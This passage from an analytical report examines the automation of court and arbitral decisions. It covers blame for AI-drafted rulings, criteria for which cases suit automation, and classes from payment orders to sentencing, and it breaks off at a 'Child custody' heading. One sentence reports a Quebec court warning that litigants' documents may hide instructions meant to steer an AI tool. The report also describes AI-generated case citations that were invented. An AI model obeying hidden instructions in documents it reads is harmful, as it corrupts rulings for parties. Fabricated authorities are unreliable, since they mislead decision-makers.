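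The Dane County trial also complicates Green's first step. The judge made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than the tool would have made alone, so removing the human would have harmed defendants. Green could answer that the court should have dropped the tool, which brought no measurable benefit. He does not want algorithms to run unsupervised either. He also accepts that better methods might improve review, such as making people record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. That would probably reduce automation bias in court, but it would also remove most of the time savings expected from the machine, because the judge would already have decided the case.

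His alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and then obtain public approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, and a court could test the human review on old cases before any litigant was at risk. Individual cases would still need review, because a drafting system with public approval could still miss one customer's photograph.

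### Who took the blame

Green's clearest example of a scapegoat comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. The detective was partly at fault because he could have investigated further, but he did not have the most control.

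The arbitrator in a Quebec case had much less excuse. He dismissed a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million in retroactive payments because the notice had come long after a 90-day contractual deadline. The Quebec Superior Court annulled his award in April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. According to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, the authorities he had added to those cited by the parties either did not exist or were unrelated decisions. The court inferred that an AI had probably generated them and that he had given up part of his role as decision-maker. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the annulment as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award.

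The court refused to review the arbitrator's view of the deadline, because an application to annul an award is not an appeal. It therefore did not hold that he had reached the wrong result. The fault was serious in this case because the invented authorities were central to his reasoning, and checking them might have led him to reconsider. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI or suggest that every false citation would invalidate an award.

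The arbitrator was not a scapegoat. The parties had chosen him to decide one dispute, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone made him use AI or rushed him. He could have looked up a few citations. A supplier that markets a legal research tool may also deserve criticism if the tool invents cases, but that would not excuse an arbitrator who failed to check them. The parties, who had done nothing wrong, had to start again with a new arbitrator.

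Responsibility is more divided in the cases of two US federal judges who in 2025 withdrew faulty orders prepared with the help of AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case that contained invented quotations. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order about a state law on diversity programmes after lawyers for the state pointed out serious factual errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against his chambers' policy, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used another AI tool, Perplexity, to help with a draft.

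If Neals's account is right, the intern was at fault for breaking the rule and not disclosing it. But an intern cannot issue a federal court's opinion. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual checks in their chambers, and the judges controlled those checks. Neals had also given his ban on AI only orally, and put it in writing later. The intern and the clerk would be scapegoats if the blame stopped with them, because a judge who relies on junior staff must expect them to make mistakes, with or without AI. The judges were not in a moral crumple zone, because nobody had imposed the tools on them or given them 200 drafts to sign.

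A judge can be legally responsible for a ruling without being liable for it, as a Nevada case shows. A litigant sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. He argued that judicial immunity, which protects judges from being sued over their rulings, could not apply because she had exercised no human thought. As Eugene Volokh explained in Reason, federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*, in August 2026. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so immunity applied even if the allegation was true.

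Nobody established whether the state judge signed the ruling without thinking about it, so there is no basis for calling her either a scapegoat or at fault. If she did, she was at fault unless her court had left her no realistic alternative. The litigant could still appeal or complain to the body that disciplines judges. Judges' immunity from lawsuits has a good purpose, since judges who feared being sued might rule for whichever party was likelier to sue. But a person harmed by an unread ruling cannot recover the loss from the judge who signed it, and the immunity decision did not address whether anyone else should pay.

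### Dividing responsibility fairly

A court that wants to hold judges responsible for machine-drafted rulings must first give them enough control to justify the blame. Judges first need enough time to review each draft. The court could measure how much is enough by planting drafts with known errors among the real ones and removing them before they reach the parties. If a judge who spends 2.4 minutes on each draft misses 40 of 60 planted errors, her review catches about a third of them, and the court should reduce her workload before criticising her.

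The judge also needs the original file, because the draft may omit information, and a way to see what the system searched, because a polished draft can rest on a narrow search. She should also know the system's usual faults, for example that it often overlooks photographs, so that she knows where to look for errors. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is too vague for this purpose.

A judge's power to depart from a machine's recommendation means little if using it damages the judge's career. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's warning that judges may face reprisals for deviating from recommendations, and that court software may impose efficiency targets. Even without reprisals, a rule that requires reasons only for disagreement makes it easier to agree. A court could also ask for reasons in a random sample of accepted drafts. It should still examine how judges depart from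 recommendations, because Virginia's judges were harsher to black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Reviewing many decisions together can reveal such a pattern without punishing a judge for one unpopular ruling.

Cofone argues that when a machine takes over a judge's tasks, the decision-making moves to the people who design, select, apply and oversee the machine. Liability should move to them too. The table shows one possible way to divide it among them.

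| Person or body | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Training, testing and disclosure of known faults | Defects, and misleading claims about performance |
| Official who buys the system | The choice of system and the terms of the contract | Buying it without testing it on local cases |
| Court manager | Workload, targets and the response to errors | Making proper review impossible |
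| Judge | Reading the file and deciding the case | Careless review, given adequate time and information |
| Clerk or intern | Their own research and drafting | Breaking clear rules or hiding the use of AI |

Dividing responsibility among so many people could leave a litigant with nobody to hold to account, because each can blame another. The state should therefore compensate the litigant first and then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. This would also preserve judges' immunity. Suppliers might charge more or refuse to sell to courts on those terms, but wrong rulings cause losses either way, and without such a rule the litigants bear them.

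Under this division, whoever set the quota for the judge with 200 drafts bears most of the responsibility for the four wrong rulings. The judge would share it if she knew she could not review the drafts properly and said nothing. If she asked for fewer drafts and the court refused, the court should not be able to use her signature as proof that a human had decided.

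## Features that make a class of decisions suitable

The accuracy, fairness, correctability and ethics of automated decisions depend partly on the law, the evidence and the people involved in a class of cases, so a court can assess much of that class's suitability before anyone builds a system. The table lists nine features that favour automation.

| Feature | Requirement it mainly serves | How to test for it |
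|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard of correctness | Accuracy | Have several judges decide the same 100 closed files separately, and compare their answers |
| Fixed rules instead of discretion | Fairness and ethicality | Mark every point at which the law lets the judge choose |
| Facts provable from documents | Accuracy and fairness | Decide past cases from the papers alone, and compare the results with rulings made after a hearing |
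| Many similar past cases | Accuracy | Count the cases with reliable outcomes under the current law |
| Low stakes and reversible harm | Ethicality and correctability | Find out what past losers lost, and whether a later win restored it |
| A cheap, full rehearing by a human | Correctability | Check the fee, the wait and whether the judge reconsiders the facts |
| Parties able to use that rehearing | Correctability | Ask a sample of losers who did not appeal why they didn't |
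| Little need to develop the law | Correctability | Count recent appeals that changed or clarified the rules |
| Free consent | Ethicality | Check that a party who refuses the machine gets a judge at a similar cost and speed |

### When a feature misleads

A class of decisions can have any of these features and still be a bad candidate for automation. For example, judges can agree and be wrong. Ten officials checking the arithmetic on a robodebt notice would all have agreed, although the income averaging was unlawful. The judges who decide the test files should therefore write down the rule they applied, so that someone can check it.

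Fixed rules can be unjust. Until 2019, Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, used a written schedule to set bail for misdemeanours (less serious crimes). Bail started at $500 and rose in $500 steps according to the charge and the person's record. A program could have applied these rules perfectly, but most people could not pay, and the magistrates who then saw them for a minute or two nearly always kept to the schedule.

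Documents tend to come from the better-organised party. A landlord's ledger may give a precise figure for what a tenant owes but leave out £400 she paid the caretaker in cash. Documents can also mislead a machine in ways that would not affect a person. Quebec's courts warn in their guidelines for judges, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), that papers from the parties may contain hidden instructions that influence an AI tool.

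Even a language model that needs no past cases for training needs them for testing. A court needs about 600 test cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one case in 200. But a large archive may contain little information. If nobody defended 9,000 of 10,000 past claims, most of the recorded outcomes show only what the claimants asked for.

In Harris County, everyone arrested for a misdemeanour now has access to a public defender, and a judge may review the magistrate's bail ruling on the next business day. But someone jailed on a Friday night usually has to wait until Monday, and by then he may have missed two shifts and lost his job.

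The overall rate of appeals can hide differences in who is able to appeal. If landlords and tenants lose the same number of rulings, but landlords appeal 38% of theirs and tenants 2%, the overall rate is 20%, which looks healthy. A shortage of appeals can also make the law look settled when it isn't. A count of published rulings against robodebt in its early years would have missed Terry Carney's decisions, which were unpublished.

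It is easy to record that someone consented to an automated decision, but hard to judge whether that consent was free and informed. A landlord could put a clause in every tenancy agreement sending disputes to a machine, and his tenants would sign it because they need somewhere to live. A court should ask for consent after the dispute has arisen, when both sides know what they are giving up.

### Simple cases and small sums

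A case's simplicity is separate from its value, though people often propose automating "simple, low-value" cases as if the two words meant much the same. A £2 million claim over an unpaid invoice is simple if the company admits the debt, but a court hearing a plumber's £900 claim may have to decide whose account of the boiler to believe.

A small sum can also have large consequences, which a system that sorted cases by amount would miss. Suppose the law lets a landlord evict anyone who owes at least two months' rent. A tenant whose rent is £700 a month admits owing £1,250 but disputes a further charge of £180. That charge decides whether she can lose her home, because it would take her debt from £150 below the £1,400 threshold to £30 above it.

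Even when no home is at risk, £180 might pay for three weeks' food for the tenant but be a negligible sum for the landlord. A better test of low stakes is therefore what the losing party would have to go without, and whether a refund six months later would make up for it. This test is harder to automate than a limit on claim size, but a court can use rough substitutes, such as whether the person receives benefits or whether the ruling could lead to eviction.

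### The Harris County bail study

Judges may follow rules that are not in any statute. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, published in August 2026, looks for such rules in Harris County's bail hearings. Under a 2019 court-supervised settlement, most people arrested for misdemeanours are released automatically, without a hearing. Exceptions, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, may go before a magistrate. The magistrate can release them on a personal bond, which is a promise to return, but can demand money only if there is clear and convincing evidence that they are dangerous or likely to flee.

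The researchers examined 22,361 of these cases from 2020 to early 2025. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of them. For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers fitted a small decision tree, a chain of at most five yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's rulings.

That figure leaves out about 18% of the cases, which the researchers set aside because none of the best-fitting trees for the magistrate could explain them. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining cases and none of those set aside, it matches only about 70% of all cases. The trees did better than a rule of refusing everyone in that they also identified many of the people whom the magistrates released.

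The researchers read 100 of the cases they had set aside and attributed all of them to noise in the data. Some involved form errors or records from other counties. In others, the magistrate had learned something that the database did not contain. One man said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. Two family assault cases had similar recorded features, but a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, while a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby did not. Courts hold hearings largely to learn such details, even though someone fitting a formula would treat them as noise.

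A magistrate might think carefully about every defendant and still usually reach the result that age and warrants would predict, so the trees do not show that the magistrates failed to consider people individually. The differences between magistrates are more worrying. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the trees gave opposite results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Whether a defendant was African American was among the 15 most important features for 12 of the 21 magistrates.

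There may be good reasons for some of this disagreement. The cases were matched only on recorded features, so two "similar" cases could differ in something the magistrates heard, and the magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat. But two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time, so agreement of only 55% suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others.

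A single program would remove these differences, which is a reason to automate. However, the county would have to choose one of 21 formulas or write a new one, and the study has no data on whether released defendants came back to court or reoffended. Choosing a formula would also replace the standard of clear and convincing evidence with a rule, which is a decision for whoever makes the law. Harris County has already made such a decision openly for most misdemeanours, by releasing people automatically. For the remaining hearings, the study supports common guidance for magistrates better than it supports automation. It also shows why a court should look for fixed rules in the law rather than in its judges' habits.

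### Where rule-makers draw the line

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion is a choice between consequences, such as whether to close a dirty restaurant or give it a warning. A margin of judgment is freedom to decide whether a loosely worded condition is met, such as whether an exam answer is adequate. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss.

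The German test is easy to apply because a lawyer only has to read the statute, but it does not account for the stakes. A rule that stops someone's benefits on a fixed date would pass if another provision authorised automation, even if the person would have nothing to live on. The test also governs administrative acts, not court rulings.

Under Article 47 of France's data protection act, a court ruling that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule dates from 1978, though its wording has since changed. It would seem to bar a sentence based on a COMPAS score but not a program that calculates interest. Unlike Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, it does not contain the word "solely", so a judge's signature does not by itself exempt a ruling. Deciding when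 a ruling is "based" on a score is hard. If a French judge read a score and then gave other reasons, the ruling would raise the same doubts as the sentence given to Eric Loomis.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, sorts AI tools by risk in its Resolution 615 of March 2025. Prohibited tools include those that do not allow human review, predict crime or reoffending from personal traits, or rank people by behaviour or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. Tools that weigh evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk, and are allowed with extra checks. A tool that prepares supporting text for a judgment is low-risk if the judge supervises it and settles the final version.

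Quebec's courts take almost the opposite view of drafting. In guidelines dated 31 August 2026, they advise judges not to use generative AI to assess evidence or credibility, interpret disputed facts, determine an outcome or write the reasons for it, however small the claim. They conclude in the preamble that "judging is an exclusively human act." Judges may consider using AI for minor tasks, such as putting facts they have already identified in date order or producing a strictly descriptive summary.

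Under the guidelines, AI may report who said what and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant. That distinction is hard to maintain because a two-page summary of a 40-page statement has to leave out most of it, and choosing what to leave out requires deciding what matters. The guidelines are also only recommendations. In *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) points out that judges need not disclose their use of AI, so a litigant may be unable to tell whether a judge followed the guidelines.

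India's Supreme Court published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* in June 2026. They were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). The draft presumes that courts should adopt AI responsibly, and requires anyone who refuses or restricts a tool to give written reasons. But it forbids courts from reaching any ruling by algorithm alone, and bans AI risk scores outright, including scores for flight, reoffending, bail eligibility and witness credibility.

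India's draft would therefore exclude even a bail score that predicted better than judges. This protects defendants from opaque or biased scores, but if the New York simulation is right, it could also keep people in jail who would have been released under a good score. The draft is also too permissive in one respect. It requires officials to verify AI output before using it, but lets the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing.

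The Supreme Court of India also separates adjudication, which applies law to facts to determine people's rights and liabilities, from administration, which includes calculating court fees and scheduling hearings. Fees mostly follow fixed rules, so a machine could safely do much of that work. Scheduling is riskier to automate because a defendant in jail has far more to lose from a late hearing than a company waiting for an invoice.

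None of these five sets of rules bases its limits on the amount in dispute, which is sensible because even £180 can matter to a tenant. They differ mainly in what they classify: the legal rule in Germany, what the court is assessing in France, the tool in Brazil, and largely the task in Quebec and India. A court needs to consider all four, since a harmless tool can do damage when used for the wrong task.

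### Coglianese and Lai's test for public agencies

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) proposes a three-stage test for government agencies. An agency should first check that it has enough money, expertise and data, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, and data that represent the people the system will judge. If it falls well short on any of these, it should not automate. For example, DNA data can help establish whether a sample matches a defendant, but no large dataset can show whether he drove through a particular junction on 23 July.

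The agency should then ask whether the system would improve on the current process in how well it does the task, how it treats the people who use it and how it affects society more widely. The system only has to be better than the current process, not perfect. Finally, the agency should justify the system publicly, and do so more thoroughly the more it displaces human judgment and the higher the stakes. Coglianese and Lai suggest publishing test results and running the system alongside human officials for a time.

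Much of this test suits courts, especially the trial period. A mathematical goal matters less for a language model, which can follow instructions in words, but a court still needs agreed answers to test the model against. Other parts of the test change when a court is making the decision.

According to Coglianese and Lai, courts can still review an agency decision made without any official's involvement. If a court automates its own decisions, only a higher court can provide that outside check. There may be no higher court, or the losing party may be unable to afford an appeal.

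Courts also have less freedom than agencies to set the goal of an automated system. An agency can ask the legislature and the public how much accuracy to give up for more equal outcomes. A court would be making policy if it made this choice itself, and would endanger its independence if it took instructions from a minister. The legislature would have to make the choice in a statute.

"Better than the status quo" is also a weaker justification in court than in an agency. When an agency wrongly grants a benefit, all taxpayers share the cost, but when a court wrongly decides a civil claim, the whole loss usually falls on one party, who may reasonably want more than an assurance that errors have become rarer on average. A court also cannot use the risk of controversy, which the third stage is partly designed to manage, to decide how thorough it must be, because the people with the most to lose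 may be the least able to cause controversy.

### The features in order

A court should treat each feature as a limit on the mode of automation, so that a class of decisions gets only as much automation as its weakest feature allows. This is safer than a weighted sum, which could let a strength such as ten thousand past cases offset a serious weakness such as a rehearing that nobody can use.

If any of the following is missing, a machine should not decide the cases at all, even with an appeal:

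1. **An agreed standard of correctness.** Without one, nobody can test whether the machine is accurate.
2. **Fixed rules.** If the law leaves a choice between outcomes, someone with authority must make that choice and answer for it. A loose word such as "reasonable" need not exclude a class if judges' separate answers to the test files are close together and rest on the same lawful rule.
3. **A full, cheap rehearing that the parties can use.** Without it, a decision with an appeal is in practice a final one.

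In these classes a machine may still advise. It may draft too, but only if the judge has time to reach her own decision.

A class of decisions that lacks one of the other features can still be automated, but in a more limited mode. If a wrong decision would cause grave or irreversible harm, the machine should at most draft the decision, because a rehearing may come too late. If the facts depend on the credibility of witnesses, the machine should only advise, and the judge should hear the witnesses before she sees any suggested finding. The machine should also only advise if there are too few past cases to test it properly, but it can do more once the court has collected enough. Unsettled law is the least serious obstacle. The court can let a machine decide routine cases if a judge receives every case in which a party argues that the rule is wrong, along with a random sample of the rest.

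Unlike the other features, free consent can raise the limit on what may be automated. A machine's first ruling does not need the parties' consent if they can get a proper rehearing, but its final ruling needs consent from everyone with a serious stake in the result. Two traders who understand the risks may even accept a machine's ruling without an agreed standard of correctness. The tenant who signed her landlord's clause has not freely consented, so although a machine could add up her rent, a judge should decide whether she owes the disputed £180.

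## Six classes of decisions judged by the criteria

The limits on automation are loosest for undisputed debts and tightest for child custody. Contract disputes decided on documents alone, personal injury damages, pretrial release and sentencing fall in between, in rough order of difficulty.

### Undisputed payment orders and fixed penalties

If the boiler customer had never answered the plumber's £900 claim, the plumber could have asked for a payment order. The court checks the form and sends the claim to the debtor, without weighing any evidence. If she does not object, the claim becomes an order to pay that bailiffs can enforce.

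Computers already handle much of this. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure lets courts process payment orders by machine. The court does not examine whether the debt exists, and it must say so in the notice to the debtor. For cross-border debts, the EU's 2006 regulation on the European order for payment allows an automated check of whether the claim appears to be well founded. The debtor then has 30 days to object, without giving reasons. If she objects and the creditor wants to continue, he must prove the debt in an ordinary court. That protects her better than most appeals, in which the loser has to show why the first ruling was wrong.

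The protection fails if the debtor never sees the notice. Suppose a court issues 10,000 orders a year and 3% of the notices go to old addresses. Then 300 people have orders against them that they had no chance to contest, and a more accurate program would help few of them. Under the European regulation, such a debtor can ask for a review if she acts promptly, but she may first hear of the order when money leaves her account. Correctability is therefore the deciding criterion for this class, and it depends largely on whether notices sent by post reach the debtors.

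The best-known story about automated courts, that Estonia was building a robot judge, is wrong. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated a Wired report that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a machine to decide small claims. Vasdani (2019), in *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*, gave the limit as €7,000. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and denies that Estonia's public sector ever had such a project, or even the ambition.

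The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, which made up about half of all civil cases. Software already tracked the deadlines and produced and sent the documents, which needed no signature. Court officials ran the procedure and still checked some details by hand, including debtors' addresses. Having people check addresses is sensible because a debtor can object to a wrong sum only if she receives the order.

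A debtor who does read the notice may stay silent because she doesn't know she has a defence. Suppose her loan contract charges £400 for one late payment, a penalty that consumer law forbids. She did borrow the money, so she assumes she owes the penalty as well. In *Bondora* (2019), a case about an Estonian lender's claims against borrowers in Spain, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that courts handling European payment orders must be able to ask the creditor for the contract terms, so that they can check for unfair ones. A program that checked only the form would miss the penalty.

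Fixed penalties work in much the same way. A statute sets the fine, a camera records the facts, and the driver either pays or contests the fine. England's Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 goes further for some minor offences. It provides for automatic conviction and a standard penalty, without a magistrate, when a defendant pleads guilty online and accepts the procedure. Someone with a good defence might plead guilty just to end the case quickly, so the website should explain the common defences before the defendant enters a plea.

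A machine can decide both kinds of case, as long as its decisions can be appealed to a human. Objecting should be free and should cancel the order, and the court should not enforce an order until it has evidence that the notice arrived. Consumer contracts with interest or penalty terms should go to a person first.

The most serious worry about this verdict is that making orders easier to get will lead to more claims. A company that buys up old debts could file 100,000 claims with little more effort than 100, and the people least able to deal with official letters would suffer most, as they did under robodebt. A filing fee would slow such a company down more than putting a clerk back in charge, because the clerk would see the same form and the same lack of reply from the debtor.

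### Documents-only contract disputes

When the other side does answer, someone has to weigh two accounts. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes based on documents alone. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help. Claims were at first limited to $25,000 each, according to the National Law Review. The system now takes other commercial cases too.

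Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the dispute goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it agrees, both sides submit their arguments and documents, the AI summarises them, and each side can comment on the summaries. The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, but either side can object and have that person replaced.

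According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI then summarises the key issues and the arbitrator edits the summary. Next, the AI analyses each issue and the arbitrator comments. Finally, the AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing it. Under the rules, the AI's contribution is a "preliminary decision", but according to the website, the tool does not decide cases on its own. In this report's terms, it drafts for a human to sign.

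The procedure is otherwise careful, but the parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft. Suppose a builder claims $8,000 for extra work, and the contract requires written approval. The AI's summary correctly reports that the owner texted "go ahead", and both sides confirm it. The draft then concludes that a text message is not written approval. The builder could have cited a ruling that it is, but he first sees this conclusion in the signed award. By then the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors, and courts seldom intervene. Gowling WLG notes that in the Quebec case about invented citations, the court held that even an arbitrator's error of law on a matter of public policy was no ground for annulment. Showing both sides the draft for a few days before signature would be a simple improvement.

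There is little evidence of results so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association's website nevertheless cites "early results" of 20% to 25% faster resolution and cost savings of at least 35%. These figures appear to come from tests, since Faegre Drinker attributes the same numbers to early testing and the American Arbitration Association (2025) was advertising the cost saving in October 2025, before the launch.

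The time saving is plausible, but the timetable limits it. If nobody counterclaims and each side uses its full allowance, the parties' deadlines take up 40 business days, or eight weeks, which a faster model cannot shorten. The award is due only five business days after the parties comment on the summaries. The association's more optimistic estimate in the Daily Journal, a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, would require the parties to file early.

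None of these figures measures accuracy. Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. This information would be more useful than another savings figure, although a low rate of changes could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators read them carelessly.

California may soon halt the experiment in the state. From 1 January 2027, its Senate Bill 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (2026). Arbitrators must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. California State Assembly records show that the American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, and the Daily Journal predicted that the proposed text would make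 the AI arbitrator "virtually unusable". The association can argue that an arbitrator who is free to rewrite a draft has delegated nothing, but its own phrase, "preliminary decision", makes that argument harder. How much automation US federal arbitration law allows remains an open question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

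Whether a machine may decide a dispute between businesses should depend on their consent, so a ban that applies even when both want the machine goes too far. Vos (2026) argues in *AI in Arbitration* that parties who may choose their arbitrator and the law that governs their contract may also choose a machine, and that some 60 million eBay disputes a year probably already end without a human decision. Two businesses should be free to accept a machine's ruling as final if they agree to do so after their dispute has arisen and know how the system performs. Without that agreement, the machine should only draft the ruling.

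At present, the parties can't meet the condition of "knowing how the system performs". Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, points out that past awards are often confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check what the model learned from them. If the 1,500 construction awards tended to favour owners over builders, the drafts may too. Gorer also fears a two-tier system in which large disputes get human deliberation and small ones get AI. That worry is weaker where a small business would otherwise have to write off the debt. The difficulty of checking the model, however, is serious enough to justify limiting final machine rulings, for now, to sums that both sides could afford to lose.

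### Personal-injury damages

An injured claimant has usually not chosen her opponent, and her compensation may have to support her for life. A court first decides who was at fault and how badly she was hurt, then sets the amount. Vos proposes automating only the last step.

In Edinburgh, Vos cited a report by the Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, in support. He described assessing compensation as largely a "mechanical or algorithmic exercise" once a machine has every relevant recent ruling. But the recommendation he quoted was only that the use of algorithms "be considered" for compensation claims. In his arbitration speech a few weeks later, Vos said that machines could not replace judges in these claims without legislation, and that developers had yet to build the necessary models and test them for reliability and bias.

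France has tried something similar. A March 2020 decree authorised DataJust, a justice ministry project to extract data on damages from past court decisions and use it to build a reference scale. The ministry abandoned the project in early 2022.

Part of assessing injury damages is mechanical. England sets damages for most whiplash injuries from road accidents by a statutory tariff, mainly according to how long the injury lasts. Once both sides accept the medical report, a program only has to look up the figure. No tariff exists for a scarred face or a lost career, and judges assess those losses by reasoning from earlier awards.

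Those awards may be unfair in ways a model would copy. Suppose a boy and a girl, both aged eight, suffer the same brain injury and will never work. If courts have estimated lost earnings from the average pay for each sex, they might have allowed £32,000 a year for him and £27,000 for her. Over 40 years the difference is £200,000, before any discount for early payment. A model that predicted these awards perfectly would shortchange the girl every time. Deleting the word "girl" from her file might not help, since her name or school could reveal her sex. Testers could at least change such details and see whether the award changes, which nobody can do with a judge.

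Bias may also come from missing cases. Many injury claims settle, often privately, so published awards come disproportionately from claims that the parties could not agree on. These awards are a poor guide to the ordinary claims that a machine would mostly value, for much the same reason that released defendants are a poor guide to jailed ones. And if the machine set most awards, its own figures would become the precedents for its successor. Sending one in 20 claims, chosen at random, to a judge who has not seen the machine's figure would continue to provide independent awards to compare with the machine's.

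Fairness is the deciding criterion for this class. A machine could apply the whiplash tariff now. It could value other minor injuries once judges who value the same files separately are shown to reach similar figures, and tests with altered files show no bias. Either side should be able to have a judge value the claim afresh. For a life-changing injury, the machine should at most draft a valuation, because a claimant who has waited months for money to adapt her home can't get those months back.

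Insurers might undermine even the modest version. An insurer that handles thousands of claims would soon learn which injuries the machine undervalues. It could accept those awards and appeal against the generous ones, while each claimant sees only her own. If that happened, a right of appeal open equally to both sides would push awards down. A court would have to publish appeal results by type of injury and give claimants free advice on whether an award looks low. Without those measures, the machine should only draft awards, even in minor cases. Vos compares a couple of minutes with a two-year wait, and that difference is a good reason to pay for the measures.

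### Pretrial release

Unlike an award of damages, a bail decision rests on a prediction that a later event can prove wrong. On accuracy alone, bail would be among the best candidates for automation, and the New York simulation suggests that a good model could outperform the judges.

The high stakes and slow correction count against automating the decision to detain. A rehearing often comes too late to save a wrongly jailed man's job, and he has not been convicted of anything. The law also usually gives the judge discretion, because someone has to decide how high the risk of a missed hearing must be to justify detention. Ethicality and correctability therefore limit the machine to advice on whether to detain. It should not draft the ruling either, at least where hearings last only a few minutes, because the magistrate would have no time to form her own view.

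Release is different from detention. A legislature can list charges for which everyone is released unless the prosecutor asks for a hearing, and a program can apply that list at any hour without waiting for a magistrate. The program can release people but not jail them. Harris County already releases most people accused of misdemeanours automatically. A mistaken release can also do irreversible harm to a victim, so the list should exclude violent charges and breaches of protective orders.

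People in jail have the strongest objection to this conclusion. If the New York result held elsewhere, courts could release as many as 419 of every 1,000 people they now detain, with no increase in crime. A court that treats the algorithm only as advice would keep many of them in jail to preserve a human decision they might gladly give up, so it would be hard to tell them that the hearing was for their benefit.

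The main evidence against the complaint is the record of real tools, such as the one in Dane County that brought no measurable benefit. But if a local trial reproduced the New York result, there would be a strong case for going further. The first step could be to make a recommendation of release binding unless the judge gives written reasons for detention, so a human would still make every decision to jail someone.

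### Sentencing

No later event can show that a sentence was right. If a burglar serves two years and never offends again, the sentence may have reformed him, he may have been about to stop anyway, or one year might have worked as well. Even if a court could predict reoffending perfectly, it would still have to decide how much punishment the burglary deserved.

Consistency is still worth having, but it doesn't by itself make sentences just. Suppose burglars with similar records get anything from 12 to 36 months depending on the judge, with an average of 24. A machine that gave them all 24 would remove the disparity. But if the just sentence were 18 months, each burglar would serve six months too many, and 1,000 burglars would serve 500 years too many in total, the same excess as before. The machine would also replace the few judges who had been giving 18 months and explaining why.

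Chinese courts are the main example of large-scale AI use in sentencing. According to Vos, judges there use it routinely. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts that formally limits this use. Under that opinion, AI results serve only as a reference, judges must make the decision and bear responsibility for it however advanced the technology becomes, and they may stop using a tool at any time.

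Judges may be less free in practice, given the AI monitoring that Satterthwaite described. A judge who thinks 18 months is right when the system suggests 30 may lawfully impose 18, but she knows her superiors could see the difference and ask about it. A useful study would measure how often judges depart from the suggestion and what happens to them afterwards. Without such figures, the wide use of these tools is not evidence that they improve sentences, and the official rule is only weak evidence that judges still decide the sentence.

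Accuracy and ethicality together limit the machine to advice on sentencing, because the law leaves a moral choice open and because mercy and the duty to answer for a punishment both call for a person. The advice can still help a judge who first writes down a provisional sentence and then sees what similar offenders received. If she had written 40 months and the middle half of 100 comparable sentences ran from 18 to 30 months, she would have to reconsider or explain the difference. A fixed-rule program can also deduct the days already served and check the sentence against the statutory maximum, since neither step involves a choice.

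Judges may ignore advice, as they mostly did in Pennsylvania. A burglar who draws a harsh judge would then still serve extra months to preserve other people's idea of what a judge is for. An appeal court that compares sentences would only partly reduce this harm. If the differences between sentences remain intolerable, a legislature can narrow the permitted range by statute. Judges would have less room for mercy, but legislators, unlike the people who train a model, are answerable to voters.

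### Child custody

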